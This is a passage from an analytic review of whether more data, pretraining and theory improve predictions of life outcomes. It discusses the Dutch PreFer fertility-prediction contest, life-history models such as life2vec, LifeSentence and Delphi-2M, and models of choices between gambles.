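| Demographic baseline | registers | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Best model | survey | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Intentions baseline | survey | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Demographic baseline | survey | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of those it predicted would have a child did. The best survey model identified a similar share, 66%, and 91% of those it predicted would have a child did.

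In both datasets, the best F1 is about three times that of the demographic baseline, but this ratio exaggerates the difference. The baseline predicted a child only when the probability was above 0.5, while several teams, including the winner in the register part, chose the cutoff that gave the highest F1. When 15% of people have a child, few reach a probability of 0.5 on demographic features alone, so the baseline found only 12% of the people who had one. Predicting a child for everybody would give a precision of 0.15, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.26, which is higher than the baseline's 0.19. R² and AUROC, which do not depend on a cutoff, show a smaller but still clear advantage. The register model's skill over the demographic baseline is 0.20 in R², compared with a median skill of 0.01 in the American family study, over a baseline with only one feature.

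The intentions baseline was much harder to beat, and only 38% of the survey models did so. The best survey model's F1 score was 19% higher than the baseline's.

### Correcting for different birth rates

The survey's higher score doesn't prove that it is the better source, because F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. In the survey's holdout set, 22% of people had a new child, compared with 15% in the registers. The difference comes from the way people drop out of the panel. If a member reported a new baby in 2021 and then left, the organisers knew the outcome, but they didn't know it for a member who left after reporting no baby that year, because one could still have arrived in 2022 or 2023. Outcomes were therefore missing more often for people without a new child.

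To correct for this, Sivak and colleagues first used the registers to fill in missing outcomes for panel members who had answered the 2020 family questionnaire. This enlarged the training set to 1,688 people and lowered the share with a new child to 15%. The best survey model, retrained on this set, scored 0.68 on the original holdout set. They then randomly removed people with a new child from the holdout set until it also had a 15% share, and the score fell to 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.69. The register model's score of 0.59 lies within that interval.

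They also compared the two models on the same people by linking the survey's holdout set to the registers. The survey model's mean squared error was 0.09 and the register model's was 0.12, a difference too large to be explained by sampling chance. The comparison may slightly favour the survey model, because its training cases came from the same panel as the holdout set and some groups may be underrepresented in that panel. Even so, the survey model, trained on fewer than two thousand people, did at least as well as the register model, trained on about four million.

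### What the additional millions contributed

To test how much the size of the registers mattered, the organisers retrained the winning register model on random subsets of its training data. With a training set as small as the survey's, the model's F1 was 0.50. The score rose until the training set reached about 100,000 people, after which gains were marginal. Increasing the number of cases roughly 4,000-fold raised F1 by 0.09, and most of that gain came from the first hundredfold increase.

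The flat curve between 100,000 and 4 million cases is strong evidence that this model had no large learning error left at 100,000. The number of cases grows 40-fold over that range. If the learning error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases (b = 0.5 in the formula for learning curves), it falls by 84%, so a large error at 100,000 cases would have led to a visible gain.

The survey's curve provides much weaker evidence. Its gains diminished beyond about 1,000 cases, but the curve ends at 1,688. On the same assumption, the learning error would fall by only 23% between those two sizes, which is easy to miss with a holdout set of 395 people. The register model continued to improve well past 1,000 cases, so it would be surprising if a survey model with 86 variables had learned nearly everything by then. If it had, the reason may be that much of the survey's information is in the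 questions about intentions, and a model needs few cases to learn what those answers mean.

Stork Oracle's entries fit the idea that more survey cases help a little. The team roughly tripled its training set by adding cases from three years earlier, using data up to 2017 to predict births from 2018 to 2020. Its first entry, without these cases, had an F1 of 0.68, and its second, with them, had 0.70. The team also changed some variables between the two entries, so the gain may have another cause.

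### Stated intentions and the value of both sources

The organisers retrained two survey models without any questions about intentions. The F1 score dropped from 0.76 to 0.65 for the best model, and from 0.71 to 0.54 for another model that used all available variables from 2017 to 2020. Other questions therefore could not replace the ones about intentions, at least at this sample size.

Registers record past events, such as a marriage, a new job or a move. Two couples can have the same ages, incomes and housing while one is trying for a baby and the other has decided against it. Asking them reveals this difference, which another million register cases could not do. Sivak and colleagues suggest that intentions summarise factors that neither dataset records, such as the costs and rewards people expect from having a child. Part of the explanation is that one of the nine categories in the intentions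 baseline covers respondents who are pregnant or have a pregnant partner, while the register data available to contestants had no medical files that could have revealed a pregnancy.

Still, many people who intend to have a child do not have one within three years. Respondents who hoped for a child within three years were considerably less likely to have one than those who hoped for one within one or two years. They may have waited before trying or hoped to find a partner first. Of 337 women with a partner who said they expected no more children, 12 had one anyway.

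Since the sources contain different information, the organisers tried combining them. They gave the survey model one extra feature, the register model's predicted probability for the same person. This raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. (The 0.63 here comes from a survey model without the cases from three years earlier, and equals the corrected score above by coincidence.) They then varied the register model to find out where the gain came from.

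| Register model that supplied the extra feature | F1 of the survey model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| Same people as the survey, shared features only | 0.60 |
| 1,600 other people, shared features only | 0.63 |
| 50,000 or 500,000 people, shared features only | no improvement |
| About 4 million people, shared features only | 0.65 |
| About 4 million people, all register features | 0.68 |

The organisers attribute the gain partly to a very large sample from which to learn patterns in features that both datasets contain, and partly to features that only the registers have. The total gain is plausible, but how it divides between the two is uncertain. The survey's holdout set contains fewer than 90 people with a new child, and correctly identifying one more of them raises F1 by roughly 0.01. The gain of 0.02 attributed to sample size is therefore equivalent to correctly identifying about two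 more people. It is also odd that half a million cases produced no gain and 4 million did, when the register model's own curve was almost flat over that range.

### A ceiling from reproductive biology

Even if a model had every relevant fact about a couple in 2020, it could not predict with certainty whether they would have a child by the end of 2023. Sivak and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much this uncertainty limits F1. They drew on methods from earlier work by Granholm, Gauthier and Stulp (2025), who simulated the reproductive lives of Dutch women in *Examining the relationships between education, coresidential unions, and the fertility gap* to study why couples have fewer children than they intend.

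The PreFer simulation starts with 1,231 women from the survey whose age, partnership status and intentions were known. The researchers drew from them at random, with repetition, to create one artificial population of 1,382 people for the survey's ceiling and another of 500,000 for the registers' ceiling. Each artificial woman received a random fecundability (the chance of conceiving in a month of unprotected sex) and a random age at which she becomes sterile, both drawn from distributions observed in real populations. Her fecundability declined with age.

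In the simulation, every woman who has a partner and intends to have a child within three years starts trying immediately and continues every month. Whether she conceives in a given month is random. If she does, whether the pregnancy ends in a live birth is also random, with a probability that depends on her age. Women without a partner have no children. Women who have a partner but do not want a child have one only if their contraception fails, which happens to some of them at random.

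Nobody has good data on how many Dutch births result from contraceptive failure, so the researchers tried shares from 1% to about 17%. The upper end is the share of births in the Netherlands that are unplanned. Some of these occur because people used no contraception, and not using it is partly predictable from age, education and income. To make failures account for 1% of all births, the simulation adds 0.01/0.99 unplanned births for every planned one.

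Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to part of the simulated population, using age, partnership status and intention, and tested it on the rest. The simulated outcomes depend only on these three variables and chance, so the regression's errors are due to chance. A more flexible model gave almost the same results.

| Share of births from contraceptive failure | Ceiling on F1, survey | Ceiling on F1, registers |
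|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 17% | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Chance in conception lowers the ceiling only slightly because the period gives women many months in which to conceive. A child born by the end of 2023 must usually have been conceived in the first 27 months. A woman with a fecundability of 20% has a chance of 1 − 0.8^27, or more than 99%, of conceiving in that time. With a fecundability of 5% the chance is 75%, so chance matters mainly for the less fertile. (Both figures ignore pregnancy loss.) Contraceptive failures have a larger effect at the upper end of the range because the regression cannot predict them. If they make up 17% of births, recall can be at most about 83%, which is the recall the researchers report.

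### What the gap below the ceiling can show

The best survey model scored 0.76, which is 0.10 to 0.18 below its ceiling. The register model falls short by 0.29 to 0.37. To reach the ceiling, the survey model would have to raise its recall from 66% to between 83% and 99% without losing precision. Across all rounds of the contest, recall among the precise entries rose by only eight percentage points.

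The ceiling already allows for the random timing of conception and the risk of losing a pregnancy, so these cannot explain the gap. Missing features, imperfect methods and other kinds of chance can explain it, but the simulation cannot separate their effects. It assumes that nobody changes their mind, that couples who want a child start trying immediately and stay together, and that single people remain childless. But a respondent who was single in 2020 may have met someone in 2021, and a couple may have split up or postponed a child after losing a job. Allowing for such events would lower the ceiling and show that chance explains part of the gap that now seems due to inadequate data or methods.

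The ceiling could also be too low, because the simulation treats differences in fecundability between women of the same age as random, when some of them have genetic or environmental causes that better data might capture. Sivak and colleagues think their ceiling is probably too high on balance, and the simulation's assumptions support this view, since most people's lives change more in three years than the simulated ones do.

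The ceiling for the registers comes from the same survey respondents, and the regression behind it uses their stated intentions, which the registers do not contain. It therefore applies to an ideal dataset, and the irreducible error with the actual register features must be larger. Nobody has estimated that error. A large part of the gap between the register model and the ceiling could remain however good the method becomes.

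In their July 2026 conference abstract, *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data*, Sivak and Stulp wrote that modest accuracy "may reflect the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes". The longer paper explains it more carefully, listing imperfect data, imperfect methods and chance that the simulation leaves out. This longer list fits the results better, because births became much harder to predict without the questions about intentions.

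### Other models and richer features

The learning curves describe only the two winning models. The organisers say that other methods, or a richer set of features, could benefit more from a larger sample. The winning register model used about 100 hand-selected variables. With so few features, a model has relatively little to learn, and its performance levels off early. A model with thousands of features might still be improving at 4 million cases.

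The organisers support this caveat by citing "More Data, Modest Gains", a manuscript by Cantrell and others that is not yet public. It probably grew out of a project on how sample size and the number of features affect predictions from Dutch administrative data, which Cantrell lists as work in progress in *Publications*. The title suggests that extra data helped only a little there too, but the title alone doesn't show how far the result extends.

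The other entries in the register contest offer some evidence on the same point. One team added several hundred variables calculated from people's relatives, neighbours and colleagues and reached an F1 of 0.57. A transformer first trained on about 19 million life histories, written as sequences of events, also scored 0.57. So did Cruijff, a language model fine-tuned on short written biographies made from the registers. All three used information that the winner had left out, and none scored higher. The five best models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, and combining models in three ways did not improve the predictions.

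Cruijff's score reveals little about language models, however, because each biography included a prediction from a decision-tree model. The team reports that this prediction accounted for most of the performance. *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes* (Satish, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, adds that biographies alone beat a simple demographic benchmark and that the tree model's predictions improved the results further. A separate entry put Stork Oracle's own predictions into the biographies and scored only 0.50, while those predictions scored 0.59 by themselves.

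Computing power was also limited. The registers are confidential, so teams had to work in a secure environment without internet access and book time on its processors five days ahead. The Cruijff team limited its biographies to about three pages and used a small language model with 8 billion parameters. Another team gave up on a neural network for social networks because of these restrictions. The contest is therefore good evidence that standard methods had extracted most of what they could from the registers, but weaker evidence about what larger models could do if they read the records in full.

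### When larger behavioural datasets keep paying

Research on consumer behaviour had found a different pattern a decade earlier. Junqué de Fortuny, Martens and Provost built prediction models for nine applications, ranging from book reviews to banking transactions. Accuracy kept rising as the datasets grew, "even to very large scale", according to their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Predictive modeling with big data*. They recommended that companies with such data collect both more cases and more features. Provost, writing for New York University's business school, advised that in many situations companies should build models from the largest datasets they could manage.

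These datasets were fine-grained and sparse. A feature might be whether someone had paid a particular shop, and almost everyone's value for almost every feature is "no". The researchers, quoted in Knowledgespeak's *Predictive Modeling with Big Data*, explain that "certain telling behaviors may not be observed in sufficient numbers without massive data". As an invented example, suppose that one person in 100,000 pays a shop for fertility tests. A training set of 100,000 people contains about one such customer, too few to learn from. A set of 4 million contains about 40, enough to notice that many of them soon have a child. With thousands of such shops, each increase in sample size makes another group of features usable, so the curve can keep rising long after a model with 100 common features has levelled off.

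The two findings are therefore compatible. Age, income and number of children are recorded for nearly every resident, and 100,000 people are plenty to learn how these variables relate to births. But the nine applications do not show that fine-grained data would make births much more predictable. Their outcomes were mostly commercial, and a gain too small to matter for predicting one person's life can still be valuable to a bank with millions of customers.

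In the Danish study *Task-specific information outperforms surveillance-style big data in predictive analytics*, Bjerre-Nielsen, Kassarnig and colleagues (2021) followed 521 students at a technical university for two years. They collected behavioural data on class attendance, phone use during lectures, time on campus and contacts with other students, and surveyed the students' personalities. They also had administrative data from before enrolment on the students' school grades and their parents' education, income and wealth. They used each source to predict whether a student's university grades would fall in the bottom 20%, the middle 60% or the top 20%.

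The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average share of correct predictions across the three groups. Random guessing would score 33%. The behavioural and personality data reached 43%, and the administrative data reached 58%. Using both was no better than using the administrative data alone. When the researchers regrouped the features, a model using only past grades beat a model using all the other features by 18 percentage points. Past grades seem to resemble stated intentions in PreFer, in that a few measures closely related to the outcome were more useful for prediction than a large amount of general information.

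The students came from two year groups at one university and, as Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues note, varied little in age and background. The study also cannot show whether predictions keep improving as behavioural datasets grow. It had a lot of data about each person but only 521 people, and the researchers condensed the phone records into a few summary measures, such as the share of classes attended. This would have removed any rare but predictive behaviour, and no model could have learned from such behaviour with so few students anyway.

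Testing the idea on a life outcome would require records of individual actions for millions of people, and of what later happened to them. PreFer's transformer came closest because it used dated events from whole life histories, but records of job and address changes are much less detailed than records of individual purchases.

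## Pretrained models of life histories in Germany, Britain and Denmark

According to *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, the transformer in the Dutch contest was a fine-tuned version of life2vec, a Danish model that treats a life as a sequence of dated events. Its developers had millions of life histories to train it on, but most social scientists work with surveys that follow thousands or tens of thousands of people. Pretraining might partly make up for these smaller samples. Computing power and general text are much easier to obtain than another 100,000 life histories, but how many life histories they can replace depends on what the pretraining data contain.

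### A life as a sequence of codes

In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) built life2vec from Danish registers of jobs, incomes and hospital contacts. From the roughly six million residents in the registers, the team kept the 3,252,086 who were between 25 and 70 and had at least 12 income records in 2015. They used 2,276,460 of these people for training.

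Each register entry becomes a short string of codes. For example, a salary payment might produce one code each for banking, the town of Køge, the income level and a manager's job. The team divided incomes into 100 levels and diagnoses into 704 categories. Each entry also includes the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008. The team arranged each person's entries chronologically into a sequence of up to 2,560 codes, which a transformer (a neural network that learns how the items in a sequence relate to each other) can process like a text.

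In pretraining, the team hid or replaced many of the codes and trained the model to recover the originals from the rest of the sequence. They also swapped events in some sequences and trained the model to detect the swaps. The codes start as arbitrary labels, but after pretraining, the model's internal representations of the 100 income levels were in the correct order. The model could only have learned this order from how incomes appear in people's lives. The team then fine-tuned the model for each prediction task.

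Life2vec's pretraining data come from the same population as its tasks. Pretraining therefore adds no other populations, but it lets the model learn from people whose outcomes were not recorded. This should help most when few outcomes are available, as in one task based on a personality questionnaire that only 9,794 people in the study had answered. Life2vec predicted their answers to ten questions about extraversion. Savcisens and colleagues compared it with a recurrent network, an older type of sequence model, trained only on this task. Life2vec was significantly better on four of the ten questions. Even this modest gain may not come from pretraining, since the two models also have different designs.

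The main task was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Life2vec's yes-or-no predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the outcomes, after a correction for people whose fate was unknown. Savcisens and colleagues report that this was 11% higher than the other models they tried. They did not try gradient-boosted trees, the method that won the Dutch contest. They contrast their results with the Fragile Families Challenge, but life2vec's yes-or-no predictions can explain roughly 17% of the variance (0.41 squared), and the best Challenge entry explained 19% for school grades. Deaths and grades are too different for a close comparison, and predicted probabilities would explain somewhat more than yes-or-no predictions. Still, the figures do not suggest that detailed registers make individual lives far more predictable.

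Savcisens and colleagues did not test life2vec outside Denmark, and they urge caution about applying it to other populations. They see some promise for transfer because research shows that careers follow similar patterns across Europe. The codes for diagnoses and occupations follow international classifications, but the codes for Danish municipalities have no counterpart in other countries.

### A life as text

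Language models are trained on text that uses words such as "nurse" and "Amsterdam" in many contexts, so researchers can use the models' general knowledge if they describe lives in words. *The Book of Life approach* (Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls such a description a "book of life". It gives the example of a man named James, who lives with his parents in Amsterdam, moves alone to Leeuwarden at 19, and returns less than six months later to live with Lisa, who has never left Amsterdam. This simple story fits badly into a table with one row per person, because the table would need columns for every move, every housemate and each housemate's own history. Text can include all of this, and a language model may also have learned that Leeuwarden is a smaller city in the north.

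The team wrote software that turns register entries into such texts and produced more than 100 million of them for 4 million Dutch residents. Satish and colleagues used these texts to fine-tune Cruijff, the language model that equalled life2vec's score on Dutch births with the help of a tree model's predictions. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence so far that the approach works well. They also note that registers are unlikely to cover illegal behaviour and do not record how people experience their lives.

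### A language model trained on 65,000 Germans

A survey is a better test than the Dutch registers of whether pretraining can replace millions of life histories, because the registers already contain that many. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey with data from 1984 to 2020. They selected 65,606 people with at least ten recorded events, trained on 52,485 of them and held out the other 13,121. They fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, and needed only one graphics processor because the model was already pretrained.

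Liu and colleagues sorted events into 20 types, such as a marriage, a diagnosis or the start of a job. Each event is a line of text with its type, the person's age, the year and further details, for instance that someone began full-time work as a mechanical engineer at 24. The model also receives yearly figures on income, job prestige and satisfaction. In the main test, it was given a person's history up to some point and had to predict the type of the next event and the person's age when it happened.

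| Model | Type correct | Type and age correct | Average age error if type correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| GRU (a recurrent network) | 56.5% | 13.8% | 2.23 years |
| Transformer without pretraining | 50.4% | 8.8% | 2.81 years |

LifeSentence predicts both the type of event and the exact age correctly in 35.3% of cases, about 2.4 times XGBoost's 15.0% and less than the threefold improvement over the best baselines reported in the abstract. Its lead is only 3.4 percentage points for the type of event, so most of its advantage comes from predicting age. When it predicts the right type, it also gets the exact age in 57% of cases, compared with 26% for XGBoost.

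Much of LifeSentence's advantage in timing may come from how the models choose an age. The rival models use regression, which aims at the average age, while LifeSentence outputs the most likely number. Suppose that 60% of people have an event in the same year and the other 40% have it ten years later. The average wait is four years, but a model that predicts four years is wrong about everyone, with an average error of 4.8 years. Predicting the same year is right for 60% of people and lowers the average error to 4.0 years. The neural networks also had to place each event at least half a year after the previous one, even though several events can happen in the same year. A fairer test would train the rival models to choose the most likely year too.

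The models also received different information. LifeSentence could use the names of occupations, the level of schooling and the kind of illness. XGBoost received counts of event types, some facts about the latest events, and the most recent income and satisfaction scores. The neural networks received only event types, ages, gender and year of birth. Because the inputs differ, comparing LifeSentence with the other models cannot isolate the contribution of pretrained knowledge, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does.

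Some of the events can be predicted with little understanding of people's lives. The start of military service is almost always followed by its end. If a person had no earlier pension on record, the team inserted a retirement at age 67, so a model can predict it by learning the rule. Every test case also ends in a recorded event, so the models have to predict which event comes next but not whether one happens. LifeSentence correctly predicted death in 29.8% of the cases where it came next, against 10.3% for XGBoost, but this is easier than life2vec's task of identifying which people aged 35 to 65 would die.

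### How many lives the pretraining replaced

Liu and colleagues state in the abstract that they used roughly 45 times fewer people than earlier transformers, but in the introduction that they used about 15 times fewer than life2vec. The first ratio is close to correct, since life2vec's training set was 43 times as large as LifeSentence's and its full filtered dataset was 50 times as large. If the second ratio were correct, life2vec would have used about a million people, which matches none of its published counts.

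Even the correct ratio does not measure how much data pretraining saved, because the two models predict different outcomes in different countries. Measuring that would require learning curves for the pretrained model and for an identical network that starts from random values, both with the same task and inputs. If the pretrained model reached a given accuracy with 5,000 people and the other needed 50,000, pretraining would have reduced the number needed by 45,000. Liu and colleagues trained at only one sample size. Their transformer without pretraining is the closest match to the network that starts from random values, but it is far smaller than the pretrained model and has less information about each person.

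Pretraining can also leak knowledge of the period the model is supposed to predict. The base model dates from March 2025 and the German records end in 2020, so the model's training text covers every year in the test. The text is unlikely to contain the survey's records, which are confidential, but it does describe recessions, pension reforms and the end of conscription in 2011. A model that predicts a young man's life from 2010 onwards could draw on this. Liu and colleagues did not test for such leakage.

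The rival models also had some knowledge of the period, because Liu and colleagues divided the data by person and not by date. All models therefore trained on people who had lived through the same years as the holdout cases. The test measures how well a model can complete the life of another German from a familiar period. To test how well it would have forecast the years after 2020, the team would need to train on events up to a certain date and test on later ones, with a language model whose text ends before that date. The team also assigned people to the training and holdout sets individually, whereas the Dutch organisers kept households together. One spouse can therefore be in the training set and the other in the holdout set, with the same wedding and the same children.

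LifeSentence also reproduced several known inequalities, such as the fall in women's incomes after the birth of a child. Liu and colleagues emphasise that they gave the model no rule about this, but they trained it to estimate incomes from life histories that included births and gender, and the pretraining text probably contains many discussions of the subject. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the pattern comes from the life histories or from stereotypes in the text. The source would matter in a country where the pattern is different. They did not test the model outside Germany, and they call its transfer to societies with different institutions an open question.

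### From British volunteers to Danish registers

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested a disease model across borders, a test that is missing for life2vec and LifeSentence. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, they trained the model, Delphi-2M, on data from 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British volunteers. They then applied it to data from 1.93 million Danes without retraining or adjusting it.

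Delphi-2M processes a person's diagnoses in order, together with sex, body mass, smoking and drinking, and calculates a current rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. If λ_j is the rate of disease j, then

P(next event is j) = λ_j / Σλ_i,

and the expected time until the next event is 1/Σλ_i. Suppose that a woman's rate is 0.02 a year for diabetes and 0.18 for everything else combined. The chance that diabetes comes next is 0.02/0.20, or 10%, and the expected wait for the next event is five years. By drawing events and waiting times at random from these rates, the model can also simulate the rest of a person's medical history.

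Shmatko and colleagues tried models of many sizes and found that accuracy improved with the number of people in the training data. Larger models also improved accuracy, but only up to a size that depended on the amount of data. For the UK Biobank, the best size was about 2 million parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth of the size of the language model behind LifeSentence. Beyond that size, more computing power could not make up for the fixed number of volunteers.

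To compare the two countries, the team gave the model each person's records up to a certain date, skipped a year, and checked its predictions against the following year's diagnoses.

| | Britain | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| People | up to 471,057 | 1.93 million |
| Records end | mid-2020 | start of 2016 |
| Year predicted | mid-2021 to mid-2022 | 2017 |
| Body mass, smoking, drinking | known | unknown |
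| Average AUROC | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The team also reports an average AUROC of 0.76 for Britain, but from a different test in which the model predicted the next diagnosis even if it followed within weeks. With a gap of ten years, that figure falls to 0.70. The comparable scores are 0.69 for Britain and 0.67 for Denmark. Guessing would score 0.50, so the model's advantage over guessing was about a tenth smaller in Denmark.

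Differences in the data could explain much of this loss. The Danish records have no lifestyle information and take their diagnoses from hospitals, whereas the British ones also include family doctors' records and volunteers' own reports. Most of the British people in the test were also in the training set, though with earlier data, which may have raised the British score a little. Diseases that were easier to predict in Britain were mostly easier to predict in Denmark too, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two sets of scores.

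AUROC depends only on how a model ranks people. If every Dane had half the risk that the model predicted, the ranking and the score would stay the same, but a health ministry using the predictions to plan hospital beds would build twice as many as it needed. A good AUROC in a new country therefore doesn't show that the predicted rates are accurate for that country.

### What the model learned from the volunteers

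UK Biobank participants are richer, better educated and more often white than the British population. Most joined between the ages of 40 and 70. Because the data include only people who survived until recruitment, they contain no earlier deaths and too few cases of illnesses that kill quickly. The data therefore misrepresent mortality in the general population, and recruiting more volunteers in the same way would not remove this bias.

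The model also learned patterns that came from how the study had collected its data. Some participants' hospital records were missing, so one hospital diagnosis indicated that a person's other hospital diagnoses would be in the data too. For diseases found only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicted rates that were on average ten times higher for people who already had another hospital diagnosis than for people who didn't. Some of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but some of it reflects the gaps in the British data. A holdout set of other volunteers has the same gaps, so using them improves the model's score. The difference would be smaller in a country with complete hospital records.

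Predictions of disease probably transfer more easily than predictions of social outcomes. Diabetes damages the eyes and nerves in both Denmark and Britain, and both countries code diagnoses in the same international system. Earlier illnesses also often cause later ones or share a cause with them. By contrast, laws and customs that a life history doesn't record affect when people retire, leave school or return to work after having a child. Differences in these laws and customs produce relation shift. Diagnoses, though, depend on who sees a doctor and what the doctor tests for, as well as on biology.

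The Danish test supports this expectation for only one pair of countries, both wealthy and with public health care. Testing on 1.93 million Danes makes the score for Denmark very precise, but Denmark is only one society from which to estimate how well the model would do in Brazil or Nigeria. Nobody has trained LifeSentence or life2vec in one of these two countries and tested it in the other, so we can't compare the loss of 0.02 with the loss for a social outcome.

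### Artificial lives and artificial tables

Shmatko and colleagues trained a new version of Delphi-2M only on medical histories simulated by the original model, then tested it on real volunteers. Its average AUROC was 0.74, about 0.03 lower than the original's. Simulated histories can thus preserve most of what the original model learned, which is useful when privacy rules prevent researchers from sharing records. But all the information in them comes from the original 402,799 volunteers, so simulating more people cannot reveal anything new about disease.

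TabPFN, the pretrained model that Cantrell and colleagues did not test on the American family study, uses artificial data for a different purpose. Hollmann and colleagues generated millions of artificial tables, using random rules that link some columns to others, and trained the model to predict missing entries from the rest of each table. A user gives it a real table with known outcomes and the new cases, and it returns predictions without further training. Verhagen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such models are competitive with traditional machine learning on tables, and sometimes better.

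The artificial tables contain no facts about people, but TabPFN learns from them how columns tend to be related. For example, it learns that many columns are irrelevant and that small changes in a feature usually have small effects. An ordinary model has to learn this from the real cases, which is difficult when there are only a few hundred. TabPFN can therefore reduce the learning error on small datasets, but it cannot lower the irreducible error, because it adds no features. It also avoids the leakage problem of language models, since random tables contain no information about the years it has to predict.

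This would make TabPFN a useful test for the American family study. If it predicted much better than the established methods from the same 2,121 families, part of those methods' error must have been learning error. If it did no better, researchers still could not tell whether the study has too few families or whether the outcomes could not be predicted much better from this kind of data even with more families.

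## Choices between lotteries: economic theories and flexible models on new groups of people

TabPFN learns from artificial tables that contain no facts about people. In research on choices under risk, artificial data can contain such facts, because economists and psychologists have written down theories of how people choose between gambles. Researchers can compute a theory's prediction for any gamble they invent and train a model on those predictions. Real examples are also easier to obtain than in the earlier cases, because an experimenter can invent a gamble and pay people to consider it. Researchers can therefore measure how many real examples a theory can replace, and whether theories or flexible models better predict the choices of new groups of people.

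The experiments take two forms. In one, people choose between two gambles, and a model predicts what share of them will pick the first. In the other, people name the guaranteed amount they find as good as a gamble, which economists call its certainty equivalent, and a model predicts that amount. For someone who finds a guaranteed $3 as good as a coin flip for $10 or nothing, the flip's certainty equivalent is $3, even though it pays $5 on average.

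### Two theories and two gambles

According to expected utility theory, people convert each prize into utility and weight it by its probability. If a gamble pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, its certainty equivalent c satisfies

v(c) = p·v(z₁) + (1 − p)·v(z₂),

where v(z) is the utility of z dollars. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, use a common form of v with a single number to estimate, η. For gains it is

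v(z) = (z^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η).

With η = 0, the gamble is worth its average payout. As η increases, the value of each additional dollar falls faster. For the coin flip, η = 0.42 gives c = 10 × 0.5^(1/0.58), or about $3.

Cumulative prospect theory is a later version of the prospect theory that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It allows people to treat losses differently from gains and to misjudge probabilities. A gamble has the value

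w(p)·v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))·v(z₂),

with v(z) = z^α for gains, v(z) = −(−z)^β for losses, and

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

The function w turns the stated probability into the weight people give it. With the invented values α = 0.9, δ = 0.51 and γ = 0.6, the coin flip's 50% gets a weight of 0.34, and the certainty equivalent is again about $3.

The two theories agree on the coin flip but not on a 1% chance of $100, which pays $1 on average. Under expected utility with η = 0.42, this gamble is worth less than 4 cents. Under prospect theory, the 1% gets a weight of 0.031 and the gamble is worth about $2.10. People who buy lottery tickets behave more as prospect theory predicts. No amount of data on coin flips for $10 could have shown which theory was right about the 1% gamble.

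### Small competitions that theories won

For a long time, datasets of choices between gambles were too small for machine learning. An open competition in 2015 used 90 choice problems, 30 of them for testing. The organisers entered a psychological theory called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which starts from the gambles' average payouts and adds four tendencies, such as expecting the worst outcome or avoiding immediate regret. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues compare the results on these problems in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). They measure error as the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing the first gamble. The square root of this error gives a typical miss in percentage points.

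| Model, 2015 competition | Squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard machine-learning methods, given prizes and probabilities | 0.055 to 0.074 | 23 to 27 points |
| BEAST | 0.0099 | 10 points |
| Random forest, given features taken from BEAST | 0.0087 | 9 points |
| Neural network pretrained on BEAST's predictions | 0.0053 | 7 points |

With so few problems, the standard methods were nearly useless unless they used the theory. The 2018 competition had 210 problems, and a machine-learning entry won for the first time, with an error of 0.0057 against 0.0070 for an updated BEAST. *Cognitive Science as a Source of Forward and Inverse Models*, a review of such work for robotics, concludes that, given enough data, machine learning can predict decisions better than theories can, but probably still benefits from psychological theory.

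Such small test sets make rankings unreliable. When Bourgin and colleagues repeatedly drew 210 problems from a much larger dataset, BEAST's error varied widely from draw to draw. The error was much more stable with about 6,500 problems.

### Thirteen thousand problems

The larger dataset, choices13k, contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems. Bourgin and colleagues collected it through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant worked through 20 problems and received $0.75 plus a bonus of 10% of the winnings from one randomly chosen problem. On average, 16 people answered each problem. The relevant sample size here is the number of problems, because the model has to predict how people respond to gambles it has not seen.

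Bourgin and colleagues used the dataset to measure how many real examples a theory can replace. They generated about 100,000 artificial problems, calculated BEAST's prediction for each, and trained a neural network to reproduce these predictions. They then fine-tuned the network on human choices, in small steps to preserve what it had learned from BEAST. For comparison, they trained an identical network from random starting values. They varied the number of human problems used for training and always tested on a fifth of the dataset.

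| Human problems in training (approximate) | Error without the theory minus error with it |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 |
| 400 | 0.006 |
| 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With about 100 problems, the network that started from the theory had an error of 0.016. The other network still had an error of 0.020 with 400 problems, so it needed at least about 300 more real problems to match the first. With all 10,400, both networks had an error of about 0.0095. LifeSentence, the German life-history model, lacks a comparison of this kind.

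However, the pretraining relied indirectly on data from earlier participants, because psychologists had developed BEAST from previous experiments. Bourgin and colleagues also drew the human problems from the artificial ones, so the network had been pretrained on BEAST's predictions for nearly the same problems it was tested on. A theory of a different kind of decision would presumably have reduced the need for human examples less.

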